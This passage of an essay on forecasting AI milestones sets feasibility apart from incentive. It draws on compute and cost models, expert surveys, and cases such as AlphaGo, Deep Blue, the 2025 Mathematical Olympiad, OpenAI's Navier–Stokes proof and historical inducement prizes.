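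Holding human effort fixed helps when comparing hardware. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, does this in *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), which defines "effective compute" as a combination of the amount of computing and the quality of the algorithms. To compare an old model with a newer one, METR asks how many times more computing the old algorithms would have needed to match the new model if a team had about three months to adapt them. Doubling the computing and halving the amount the algorithms need increases effective compute fourfold. Without the three months, the comparison would understate the old algorithms, which nobody had designed for so much hardware.

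One of Brundage's Atari forecasts shows how adjusting for computing can change the result. Brundage extended the trend by eye and gave an 80% chance that the best median score at the end of 2017 would be between 300% and 500%. Ape-X scored 434%, within that range, but it used far more computing than earlier systems. The best comparable result with 2016-level resources was 223%. Marc Bellemare, an Atari specialist whom Brundage consulted, thought the forecast would have failed on equal computing, and that the raw comparison was mostly "measuring the availability of resources to AI researchers". A measure of progress in algorithms should therefore discount Ape-X, but an estimate of feasibility should count it in full, because a leading lab may use all the computing it has.

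#### How much of AlphaGo was hardware

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the three-time European Go champion Fan Hui by five games to none. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the strong Go program Crazy Stone, had expected such a win to take about another decade. In early 2016 Brundage analysed how surprising AlphaGo's win should have been.

In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated Go programs' improvement and predicted superhuman play in four years, a much earlier date than Coulom's. Brundage counted Yamashita's prediction as one year off. Progress then slowed, so the same extrapolation in 2014 would probably have given a later date. Shortly before DeepMind announced its result, progress sped up again among programs with neural networks, and Facebook's program gained two or three ranks in a few months.

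One or two people worked on Facebook's program, compared with 15 to 20 on AlphaGo. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 280 GPUs and 1,920 CPUs, more hardware than any earlier Go program was known to have used. Brundage pointed out that hardware alone could move AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength.

DeepMind's 2016 paper on AlphaGo allows a finer split. It uses Elo ratings, in which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

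| Program | Hardware | Elo rating (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 CPUs | 1,930 |
| AlphaGo, smallest version | 1 GPU, 48 CPUs | 2,180 |
| AlphaGo, one full machine | 8 GPUs, 48 CPUs | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, largest version | 280 GPUs, 1,920 CPUs | 3,170 |

The largest version of AlphaGo was 1,240 Elo points stronger than Crazy Stone. Hardware accounts for 990 of those points, or 80%, counting from AlphaGo's smallest version. Adding seven GPUs to a single machine, which a university group could have afforded, contributed 710 points. Moving to a large cluster added the other 280, less than a quarter of the gap. On one machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs.

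Brundage thought that AlphaGo was probably better than earlier programs on equal hardware, but that this improvement was smaller than the one from the cluster and everything else combined. The single-machine results suggest that the new algorithms contributed more than he thought. AlphaGo used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions. Crazy Stone had no such networks, so running it on many GPUs would not have helped it much. Because the hardware's value depended on the algorithms, no single percentage can divide the credit between them.

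The larger effort also produced the algorithms. The team included David Silver and Aja Huang, who had long experience of computer Go, and trained the program on a large collection of human games. A forecaster estimating F doesn't need to separate the ideas from the chips, because a lab's budget pays for both. In 2014 the forecaster needed to estimate what 15 good researchers with plenty of hardware could do in a year or two, and the existing trend contained no example of that.

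The usual mistake with this method is to assume that each doubling of resources will keep producing the same improvement. From one GPU to eight, AlphaGo gained about 236 rating points each time the number of GPUs doubled. At that rate, the largest version would have reached about 4,100, more than 900 points above its actual rating.

#### Long-range models with an input for spending

Some forecasts of much larger milestones formally model the technical requirement separately from spending. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. One input is the computation needed to train such a system, which Cotra estimated from biological quantities such as the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. Another is the most a developer would pay for one training run,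 which Cotra put at about $1 billion for 2025, rising after that. Grace and colleagues give the model's median date as 2052.

Cotra also had to guess how fast algorithms would improve, and chose a slower rate than researchers had measured for tasks such as image classification. One reason was that nobody could work on transformative AI directly, so it would benefit only from improvements made for other tasks. A neglected milestone like the catapult game would also benefit mostly from work on other tasks.

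The Direct Approach, a 2023 model from Epoch AI, estimates the required computation from the measured relation between a language model's size, its training data and its errors. It asks how much training a model would need before a human judge could not distinguish its scientific writing from an expert's over roughly the length of a paper. The model then counts transformative AI as achieved in the first year when

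A × I × C > T

where A is the improvement in algorithms since the starting year, I is the spending on the largest training run in dollars, C is the computation that a dollar buys, and T is the requirement. With the default inputs, the median date was 2029, but the 80% range ran from 2025 to 2084.

Rearranging the formula shows that the milestone becomes affordable at a budget of T / (A × C). Suppose a task needs 10^27 arithmetic operations with 2023 algorithms. At Epoch AI's 2023 figure of 4 × 10^17 operations per dollar, the training run would cost $2.5 billion. After a tenfold improvement in algorithms and a threefold improvement in hardware, it would cost $83 million. This calculation also works for neglected milestones, but the model's spending input doesn't carry over to them, because developers expect enormous profits from transformative AI and not from an AI that plays Angry Birds.

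Epoch AI started from an estimated $61 million for the largest run of 2023 and capped eventual spending at between 0.0137% and 1.46% of world output, or roughly $16 billion to $1.7 trillion at the model's 2023 figure. The assumed growth rate determines how quickly spending moves from the starting point to the cap. The first version assumed growth of 34% to 91% a year. An October 2023 revision changed this to "between 146% and 246%", which literally means that spending more than doubles every year. But the same article gives past growth as 26% to 151%, so the new numbers may instead mean that each year's spending is 146% to 246% of the previous year's.

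| Assumed yearly growth | Largest run in 2025 | Largest run in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 34–91% (first version) | $110–220 million | $150–430 million |
| 46–146% (revision, second reading) | $130–370 million | $190–910 million |
| 146–246% (revision, literal reading) | $370–730 million | $0.9–2.5 billion |

Labs rarely publish what a training run costs, so any check is rough. Epoch AI estimated that xAI spent about $490 million training Grok 4, released in 2025. That is well above the first version's range, and only the literal reading of the revision includes it. It is about half of Cotra's $1 billion, fairly close for a guess made five years earlier, when the largest runs cost a few million dollars. The 2026 figures are harder to check because there is no comparable estimate.

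Other forecasters underestimated by more. By 2023, Epoch AI's cost estimates suggested that the 2024 spending on the largest training run predicted by participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was already too low. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters in a survey about 2025 were about right on benchmark scores but underestimated the growth of AI companies' revenue, which helps pay for training.

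Dividing a forecast into inputs doesn't guarantee that people will believe the result. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* put the tournament participants' numbers into Epoch AI's model. Superforecasters expected algorithms to become 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient each year, compared with Epoch AI's 1.6 to 4.5 times. Even so, the model gave earlier dates than the participants' overall views did. Either they doubted that enough computation would produce transformative AI, or they had not worked out what their separate answers implied.

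### Running a cheap pilot

For many milestones, a forecaster can try the task. A pilot on Angry Birds, for example, might take two weeks and cost $2,000. The forecaster would give a current model screenshots of 20 new levels, let it write and test its own aiming program, and compare its scores with those of strong players. It is best to set the budget and the pass mark beforehand, because otherwise forecasters tend to extend a pilot until it succeeds.

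If the two-week pilot succeeds, it settles the question for that budget and every larger one, but a failure is much weaker evidence. Suppose the forecaster puts the chance that the milestone is feasible for a leading lab at 60%, and the pilot has a 20% chance of succeeding if it is. A failed pilot should then lower the 60% only to about 55%. If a lab instead makes a serious attempt that has a 90% chance of succeeding if the milestone is feasible, a failure should lower the 60% to 13%.

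A pilot study's score is a lower bound on what a serious attempt would achieve, but people often mistake it for the limit. Better instructions alone roughly doubled GPT-4.5's success rate in Jones and Bergen's Turing test. Labs may also have stronger models than the ones outsiders can test.

The bound can fail in the other direction if the pilot is easier than the milestone. The model may have seen the levels during training, or the forecaster may report the best of 30 runs when the milestone allows only one.

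Scores at several levels of spending are more informative than a single pass-or-fail result. If the model reaches 40% of the best human score for $20 and 70% for $2,000, a lab's budget would probably help a lot. If it reaches 40% both times, more computing of the same kind doesn't fix the problem.

Pilot tests are much harder to run for robotics milestones, such as tuning a piano, because someone has to supply the robot arm and the piano. A forecaster could still borrow an arm and test only whether it can turn a tuning pin accurately, since that is the skill it is most likely to lack.

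### Asking experts about a fixed level of effort

Experts can estimate F directly if the question states the budget, the team and the deadline. AI Impacts' definition sets no budget, so a forecaster who needs F should ask each expert for an estimate at two or three different budgets.

Computer Go shows how much a forecast can depend on the effort the forecaster assumes. Coulom's estimate of another decade was reasonable if Go programs remained the work of a few people with modest hardware. According to Brundage, experts at a gathering about a year before AlphaGo's victory generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. Michael Bowling, whose team had essentially solved a simple form of poker, told Brundage in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. These experts may have disagreed mainly about who would work on Go, rather than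 about how hard it was.

Experts can forecast AI progress badly even when the question is clear. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* describes a survey in which experts predicted the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one calendar quarter. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower, but the experts probably expected this result years too late. Labs work hard on programming, so lack of effort can't explain the error.

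Experts can be too optimistic as well. Brundage found that the 2017 forecasts did worse where they relied on a few enthusiastic specialists or on how fashionable a field seemed, and better where they could extend a trend. A forecaster who consults experts on a neglected milestone will probably find mostly enthusiasts, since few others will have studied it.

#### What half the effort would have cost

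AI Impacts has also asked researchers directly how much effort matters. Respondents estimated how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with only half as much of some input. For hardware, they imagined that the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of five instead of 20, which is about half as far on a logarithmic scale. AI Impacts got between 59 and 71 answers for each input in 2016 and repeated the questions in 2022.

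| Input halved | Median loss of progress, 2016 survey | Median loss of progress, 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' effort | 30% | 25% |
| Fall in the cost of computing | 50% | 60% |
| Work on training data | 40% | 50% |
| Funding | 40% | 35% |
| Progress in algorithms | 50% | 50% |

The losses in each survey add up to more than 200%, so they must overlap. Funding pays for researchers and computers, for instance, and researchers produce the algorithms. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues again found that respondents thought cheaper computing mattered most, but that opinions on every input varied widely. Many people answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the question.

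The funding answers still allow a rough calculation. If progress is proportional to some power of funding, and halving the funding cuts progress by 35%, that power is about 0.6. A field with a tenth of the funding would then make about a quarter of the progress. The median respondent seems to have expected neglect to slow a field a great deal without stopping it. Neglect should slow a single milestone less than a whole field, because even a small team can use the models, chips and methods that the rest of the industry has paid for.

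## Estimating who would pay for a demonstration, and when

Once a milestone is feasible, its demonstration depends on whether somebody gains enough from it to pay. A party has reason to try when

p × R > C

where p is the chance of success, R is the reward for succeeding and C is the cost of trying. The reward may be revenue, publicity, prize money, easier recruitment or knowledge that helps with other work. The cost includes whatever the staff and computers would otherwise have produced.

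The feasibility estimate F supplies p, so dividing a budget by F gives the smallest reward that justifies spending it. With the invented figures from the previous section, the results are:

| Attempt | Budget | Reward needed for Angry Birds | Reward needed for the puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two students, one summer | $5,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| A university group, one year | $500,000 | $1.25 million | $10 million |
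| A leading lab, just under a year | $50 million | $59 million | $625 million |

The leading lab is the most likely to build an AI that wins at Angry Birds, but it would also need by far the largest reward to try. The first attempts at a neglected milestone therefore tend to come from people with little chance of success, and their failures are weak evidence that the milestone is infeasible.

Diverting staff to a demonstration can cost a lab much more than their salaries. Suppose ten engineers on combined pay of $5 million could build an AI that wins at Angry Birds in six months. If they would otherwise have added $30 million to the revenue of a coding product, the attempt costs the lab $30 million. But if a lab is already building a capability in order to sell it, the only extra cost is that of showing it in public, which may be very small.

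The simple rule also assumes that a failed attempt is worth nothing. If failure has a value L, which can be negative, the condition becomes p × R + (1 − p) × L > C. A failed attempt can teach a team something or bring publicity, but it can also embarrass the people who paid for it.

The willingness to pay, W, is the most that any single party would spend on a demonstration. If a thousand piano lovers would each give $100 to see a robot tune a concert grand, W stays at $100 until somebody pools the $100,000, for example by organising a prize.

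### Who might pay

Labs pay for demonstrations that resemble the work they sell when they want to attract customers. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* describes the 2025 final of the AtCoder programming contest, in which an OpenAI model came second among 12 entrants. The human winner, Przemysław Dębiak, received 500,000 yen, or about €2,900. OpenAI sells coding tools and can't have entered for the prize money. It called second place a "milestone", so L was evidently positive.

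Labs that want fame need a milestone that the public, or at least the researchers they hope to hire, already care about. Chess had a large audience long before computers could play it well, but few people would notice if an AI system became the world's best player of a catapult game. Most of the fame goes to whoever is first, which gives labs a reason to hurry if they think a rival is close.

States fund demonstrations for prestige, and they can keep funding ones that no company would. The timing depends on politics and public events, such as the half-marathon for humanoid robots that Beijing first held in April 2025. A forecaster who looks only at commercial rewards will underestimate W for milestones that look good on television.

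Academics need publishable results. A small university team had a good reason to work on Stratego because it required a new idea. A milestone that needs only a known method and a lot of computing is much less attractive, since the team can't afford the computing and reviewers may not find the result interesting. Some milestones are probably neglected because they are too dull for universities and companies wouldn't profit from them either.

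Hobbyists often work for free, so their main limit is the cost of computing. A few thousand dollars is a lot for most of them. They are also hard to predict, because one stubborn person who loves a game can be enough to produce a demonstration.

Bettors can profit by causing the event they bet on. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the piano robot wins costs 4 cents on a real-money market. A trader who buys 10,000 contracts for $400 receives $10,000 if the robot wins, and could spend up to $9,600 on making that happen without losing money. This might pay for a hall and some judges, but not for the robot. The trader could buy more contracts, but in a small market that would quickly raise the price. Bettors are therefore most likely to bring about a demonstration when a capable system already exists and nobody has organised the test.

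Some milestones combine parts that different funders would pay for. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a question from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament about a single system much like the one in Metaculus' weakly-general question, but with interview-level programming added. The system also had to be "trained, tested, and publicly known of". Superforecasters gave a median date of 2060, and experts gave 2046. A lab would gladly pay for the programming but not for the Atari game that the question also requires, so the relevant reward for such a combination is what someone would pay for the *last* missing part.

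A forecaster can estimate W by judging how much each kind of payer would spend and taking the highest amount. For Angry Birds, labs might spend nothing, a hobbyist $2,000, and a university $100,000 by letting a doctoral student work on it for a year, so W would be $100,000. The best guide is what similar payers have spent before, though records of this spending are better for famous milestones than for obscure ones.

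### Publicity as payment

#### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. The victory cost IBM about $5 million, according to *Deep Blue victory still a milestone 10 years later* (Alterio, 2007). That figure may not include everything IBM spent, since it had employed the machine's main designers, Feng-hsiung Hsu and Murray Campbell, since 1989. The reference publisher EBSCO notes that IBM was aware of the publicity value when it hired them.

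*Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat) reports IBM's estimate that the match brought it $500 million of free publicity. Keene's chess column *Blue funk* (1997) gives a lower estimate of $200 million. Such figures usually price news coverage as if it were advertising, and IBM would hardly have spent $200 million on chess advertisements. But suppose the coverage of a win was worth only a twentieth of the lower estimate, or $10 million, and a loss brought nothing. The match would still have been worth the $5 million if IBM had at least an even chance of winning.

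IBM benefited even when Deep Blue lost. IBM estimated that the 1996 match, which Deep Blue lost to Kasparov after winning the first game, brought over $250 million in free advertising. The 1997 purse was much smaller, at $1.1 million, with $700,000 for the winner.

Kasparov immediately asked for another match. IBM refused and retired the machine, and a spokesperson said, "We've climbed Mount Everest, and now it's time to move on." An essay on HackerNoon adds that a rematch would have taken months of preparation, and quotes Campbell saying the team had reached its goal and wanted to turn to other research. Kasparov compared IBM to an investor who takes the profits and runs.

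Both explanations fit the decision rule. A second win would have been less newsworthy than the first, while a loss would have cast doubt on the first. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Kasparov had played the better chess in 1997 and failed to use his chances, so the risk of a loss was real. For example, if a win were worth $20 million to IBM, a loss cost it $50 million and the odds were even, a rematch would lose IBM $15 million on average, before counting the cost of preparation. Keene had worked this out in advance and bet several magnums of champagne that IBM would withdraw.

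This matters for anyone who writes or forecasts a question that requires repeated success. Schaeffer and Plaat pointed out that Deep Blue had not shown it could beat other top grandmasters. If a question had required that, Deep Blue would not have met the criteria after 1997, however capable it was, because IBM had lost interest.

#### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school students, with six hard problems worth seven points each. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that its AI system had solved five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, using former medallists as graders. Google DeepMind announced its result two days later, with marks from the contest's own graders. Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 a year earlier, one point short of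 gold.

Neither company published the cost of its attempt or won any money from the contest. Both were already building general models that reason for a long time, so the extra cost of trying the Olympiad was probably modest. The organisers had also done much of the expensive work by writing new problems that no model could have seen in training, and hundreds of strong students had supplied a human comparison.

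The contest is held once a year, and most of the attention comes at that time. A system that became good enough in August 2024 would have had to wait eleven months for new problems. For milestones tied to an annual event, a forecaster should therefore put most of the probability on a few weeks instead of spreading it evenly over the year.

#### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For decades mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow that follows these equations could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that the breakdown can happen, even when any outside force on the fluid is smooth. About 10,000 AI agents, working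 together and running on an unreleased model, found the proof in 88 hours. Another model then took 17 hours to put it into a form that a computer could check.

The computing cost several times the prize. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), and OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated several million in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens, or pieces of text, across all the problems they tried. Willison (2026) calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that this much output would cost $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About 130 billion of the tokens went into Navier–Stokes, which would cost $6.5 million at the same price.

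That figure could be too high, because a public price includes a profit margin, or too low, because the unreleased model may have cost more to run than Astra and the calculation leaves out the text that the agents read. Either way, the prize alone could not have justified the attempt, even if success had been certain, and OpenAI does not intend to claim it.

OpenAI started work because its researchers heard a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. Sam Altman, the chief executive, later wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too." The rumour suggested that the problems were solvable, which made success look more likely, and that a rival would soon take the credit. Willison wonders whether a rumour of an unpublished solution may now be enough to make others spend millions of dollars.

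OpenAI also committed the money in stages. It tried all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. About 100 agents solved the Euler question in roughly 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. The Navier–Stokes work took up to 880,000 agent-hours.

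An unlikely project is much more attractive if the party funding it can stop early. Suppose success is worth $50 million, the full attempt costs $6.5 million and the chance of success is 5%. The expected reward is $2.5 million, which is less than the cost, so the attempt isn't worth making. Now suppose that a $100,000 first stage has a 10% chance of success, and that the full attempt then has a 50% chance. The overall chance is still 5%, but the party pays for the full attempt only if the first stage succeeds, and the expected profit is $1.75 million.

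Some of the publicity was bad. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems with the help of AI models, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had followed a research direction it learned about from their work. OpenAI says it did not see their work before they released it, but can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. A lab that expects this kind of dispute should subtract something from R.

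In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when AI would be able to solve long-standing problems in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2050, 27 years later. OpenAI did it in 2026. The survey allows a lab a year to do the work, so the forecast was about 24 or 25 years too late. The incentive is easy to estimate. The prize had been on offer since 2000, the fame was obvious, and a company paid several million dollars within days of thinking that success was likely. The respondents were wrong about the technology, so thinking more about who would pay would not have corrected their forecast.

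### How long until somebody can afford it

For a neglected milestone, the cost on the first feasible day may be far more than anyone will pay. If the cost starts at C and falls k-fold each year, then after t years it is C / kᵗ. Someone can afford the demonstration when this equals W:

C / kᵗ = W, so t = ln(C/W) / ln(k)

Suppose a demonstration would cost $10 million today and W is the $100,000 from the Angry Birds example. The cost has to fall 100-fold, and how long that takes depends on k.

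*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's estimates of k. It compares the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games at different dates, and finds that the cost falls about 13-fold a year. The fall is 16- to 19-fold for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year for leading models. No comparable figure exists for physical tasks, so the last row below assumes a fall of 1.3-fold a year.

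| Yearly fall in cost | Where it might apply | Wait for a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 19-fold | Mathematics, fastest estimate | 1.6 years |
| 13-fold | Epoch AI's average | 1.8 years |
| 7-fold | Games, slowest Epoch AI estimate | 2.4 years |
| 5-fold | Leading models, slowest MIT estimate | 2.9 years |
| 1.3-fold | A physical task (assumed) | 17.6 years |

The forecaster's guess at W matters much more for physical tasks than for pure software milestones, where a rough guess is good enough. If the true W is $10,000 instead of $100,000, the wait grows by 0.9 years at the 13-fold rate, but by 8.8 years at the 1.3-fold rate.

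The same formula shows how much fame sped up the attempt on Navier–Stokes. If the attempt cost $6.5 million and only the $1 million prize had mattered, a party certain of success would have waited about nine months for the cost to fall to $1 million at the 13-fold rate. A party with a 20% chance would have valued the prize at $200,000 and waited about 16 months. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown called the effort a "very expensive process" but added that such costs tend to drop.

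#### Why the real wait may differ

The rate k isn't constant. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given score falls at a rate of about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slows evenly between those two points, a 100-fold fall takes about 1.4 years from the start. For a score that models reached two years ago, a further 100-fold fall at the 4.7-fold rate takes three years.

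Part of the early fall in price may not help a lab. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge extra for a new level of performance, until competition forces the price down. A hobbyist benefits when the price drops, but a lab that runs its own model never paid the extra. One commenter on the article pointed out that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so prices may have fallen further than costs. Another expected the cost of finished work to fall much more slowly, because it includes retries, checking and paying someone to approve the result.

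Someone who can afford a demonstration may still prefer to wait, because the profit is zero when the cost first equals the reward and grows as the cost falls. If costs fall 13-fold a year, a sponsor who fears no rival and discounts the future by 10% a year does best to wait until the cost is about 4% of the reward, roughly 1.3 years after break-even. If costs fall 1.3-fold a year, the best point is about 27%, roughly five years after break-even. A serious rival removes most of the reason to wait, as the rumour about the Millennium problems did. A milestone that only one party wants can therefore be demonstrated late, even if that party wants it quite a lot.

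#### Costs that do not fall

The costs of judges, venues and human opponents don't fall as AI gets cheaper. Better chips in Deep Blue, for example, would not have lowered Kasparov's fee. Robot arms, pianos and other hardware may get cheaper, but slowly. Staff time can become more expensive as AI improves, because the same engineers could be working on more valuable products.

If these fixed costs come to S, only the rest of W is available for computing, and the formula becomes

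t = ln(C / (W − S)) / ln(k)

Suppose the computing for a demonstration costs $10 million, that cost falls 13-fold a year, and W is $100,000. Fixed costs (S) of $80,000 then lengthen the wait from 1.8 years to 2.4, and fixed costs of $99,000 lengthen it to 3.6. If fixed costs are $100,000 or more, the demonstration never becomes affordable, however cheap computing gets. A forecaster who finds that S is close to W should therefore spend more time estimating S than k. In the two-hour Turing test, for instance, the $12,600 for judges and foils rules out most hobbyists even if the model is free.

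Chess gives a rough example of how much the machine's share of the cost can fall. According to Alterio, the home version of Deep Fritz, a program that beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2006, cost $137.50 in 2007. Compared with IBM's $5 million for Deep Blue ten years earlier, that is a fall of about 36,000-fold, or 2.9-fold a year. This overstates the fall, since thousands of buyers shared Deep Fritz's development costs and already owned computers. Taken at face value, the yearly rate implies that somebody willing to spend $10,000 on the machine could have matched Deep Blue about six years later, though they would still have had to persuade a world champion to play.

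### Showing it once and using it every day

A demonstration has to be worth its cost only once, while a deployed system has to be worth its cost to every user, year after year, including maintenance. In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Svanberg, Li and colleagues at MIT studied when deployment is worthwhile for computer vision, tasks in which a machine judges what a camera sees. They asked people who knew the tasks how accurate a system would need to be, estimated what it would cost to build and run, and compared that with the wages it would save. At the costs of the time, automation was worthwhile for only 23% of the wages that US businesses paid for such work.

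One of their examples is a bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. A camera that could spot spoiled ingredients would save the bakery about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. So the absence of such cameras in bakeries was no evidence that a lab could not build one. A camera company might have paid for a single public trial as an advertisement, although no small bakery would have bought the product.

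Svanberg and colleagues calculated that if costs halved every year, automation would be worthwhile for half of the vision tasks by 2026. Their 23% is now mainly of historical interest, because they assumed that engineers would train a separate system for each task. General-purpose models can judge many kinds of photograph without special training, and Gundlach and colleagues found that language model costs fell five- to tenfold a year, much faster than halving. The share of tasks worth automating has probably risen, but the bakery still has to install the camera, connect it to the model and deal with the model's mistakes.

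The number of customers also matters. One bakery won't pay for the system, but 10,000 similar bakeries would together save about $140 million a year. A supplier that hoped to sell to all of them could afford to develop the camera and have a good reason to demonstrate it in public.

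## What prizes and public contests show

An *inducement prize* is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for the first person or team to reach a stated goal. The announcement works as a rough experiment for forecasters because it raises the reward for a demonstration without immediately changing the technology. If a team wins within a year or two, the goal was probably close to feasible when the prize was announced, and the main thing missing was somebody to pay for it. If capable, well-funded teams try for a decade and fail, the obstacle was more likely technical.

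A prize adds to R in the rule p × R > C. In the Angry Birds example, a prize of $1.5 million should attract the university group, which needs $1.25 million, but not the leading lab, which needs $59 million. Competition raises the prize each group needs. If three groups like the university's enter, each with an independent 40% chance of success, there is a 78% chance that at least one succeeds, but each has only a 26% chance of collecting the money and needs a prize of $1.9 million to break even.

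The longer a prize stays open, the harder it is to isolate the effect of the money. Materials, engines and computers all improve over 18 years, so the money alone may not explain a late win.

### Older prizes

A dash in the table marks a missing figure.

| Prize and goal | Announced | Purse | Outcome | Time to success | A leading team's spending | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kremer prize: human-powered flight round a figure of eight | 1959 | £5,000, rising to £50,000 in 1973 | Paul MacCready's team won in 1977 | 18 years | — | Human-powered flight remained a hobby |
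| Ansari XPRIZE: a private crewed craft reaches space twice in two weeks | 1996 | $10 million | SpaceShipOne won in 2004 | 8 years | About $25 million | Virgin Galactic began commercial flights in 2023 |
| DARPA Grand Challenge: a driverless desert race | 2002 | $1 million in 2004, $2 million in 2005 | Nobody finished in 2004; Stanford won in 2005 | 3 years | — | DARPA moved on to city driving |
| DARPA Urban Challenge: driverless cars in mock city traffic | 2006 | $2 million for first place | Carnegie Mellon won in 2007 | 18 months | — | Waymo opened paid driverless rides to the public in 2020 |
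| Archon Genomics XPRIZE: 100 human genomes, fast and cheaply | 2006 | $10 million | The sponsor cancelled it in 2013 | None | — | Companies kept cutting the price of sequencing |
| Google Lunar XPRIZE: a private robot lands on the Moon and travels 500 metres | 2007 | $30 million, of which $20 million for first place | Unclaimed at the 2018 deadline | None | About $100 million | One entrant crashed on the Moon in 2019 |

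The Kremer prize looks at first like a clear case of missing incentive. The British industrialist Henry Kremer raised the prize money tenfold, to £50,000, and it was won within four years. The winner, the American aeronautical engineer MacCready, later said he noticed the prize because he owed about $100,000, roughly what it was then worth. His team started in 1976 and flew the course about a year later in an aircraft made of aluminium tubes, piano wire and plastic film, none of which was new.

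But several British groups had already tried fairly hard. They had built human-powered aircraft that could fly straight but not turn well enough. They lacked MacCready's idea of a huge, slow, very light aircraft that his team could repair within hours of a crash. The larger prize seems to have worked by attracting someone with a different idea, an effect that is hard to predict from a budget.

The Ansari XPRIZE shows that the purse is a poor guide to what teams will spend. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, put about $25 million into SpaceShipOne to win $10 million. A forecaster who compared only the purse with the cost would have predicted that nobody would try, but Allen also gained fame and a technology he could license. OpenAI likewise later spent several times the value of a Millennium Prize on the Navier–Stokes problem.

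Nobody won the Google Lunar XPRIZE for a private Moon landing, even though winning would have brought fame as well as money. SpaceIL, an Israeli team, needed about $100 million, five times the first prize, and took years to raise it. Google repeatedly extended the original 2012 deadline, but not beyond March 2018. SpaceIL launched 11 months later and crashed while trying to land. The prize was too small and the deadline too early, but the crash suggests that a private landing was also still difficult in 2019.

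The genomics prize failed for the opposite reason. In *Outpaced by Innovation* (2013), XPRIZE's founder Peter Diamandis explained that companies could already sequence a genome for under $5,000 in a few days and were moving quickly towards the prize's targets without its help. Only two teams had registered. Hospitals and drug companies wanted cheap sequencing so much that the $10 million prize made little difference.

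In March 2004, the best vehicle in a driverless race run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, covered about seven miles of a 142-mile desert course. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. Sensors and computers did not improve nearly enough in those 19 months to explain the difference. The teams had learned from the first race and had more time, and DARPA had doubled the prize. The 2004 race mostly tested what a team could build in about a year, so anyone who took it as a test of feasibility would have been far too pessimistic.

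A forecaster of deployment could have made the opposite mistake after 2007, when six driverless cars completed a 60-mile course through mock city traffic. Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams and in 2009 started the project that became Waymo. The public could first pay for a ride without a human driver in October 2020, and only in one part of Phoenix. The contest cars had to perform well for one day on a closed course, whereas a taxi service has to handle rare events on public roads every day and get permission to operate there.

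### AI prizes that limit computing or openness

The sponsors of recent AI prizes often want the winner to publish the system or run it on modest hardware, as well as achieve a high score. Their prizes can therefore stay unclaimed long after a company has reached that score.

#### Olympiad mathematics

The trading firm XTX Markets set up the $10 million AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize in 2023. Half of the money is for the first publicly shared model to reach the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad in an AIMO-approved contest. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025, but they kept their models closed.

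An open system reached a gold-medal score at the next Olympiad. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that scored 30 out of 42 under official marking, one point more than it needed for gold. NVIDIA has released the models, training data and code. In official contests, then, the requirement to be open delayed the milestone by about a year. By then, closed systems were scoring higher too. Chen (2026), in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that a model from a Chinese social media company got full marks in July 2026.

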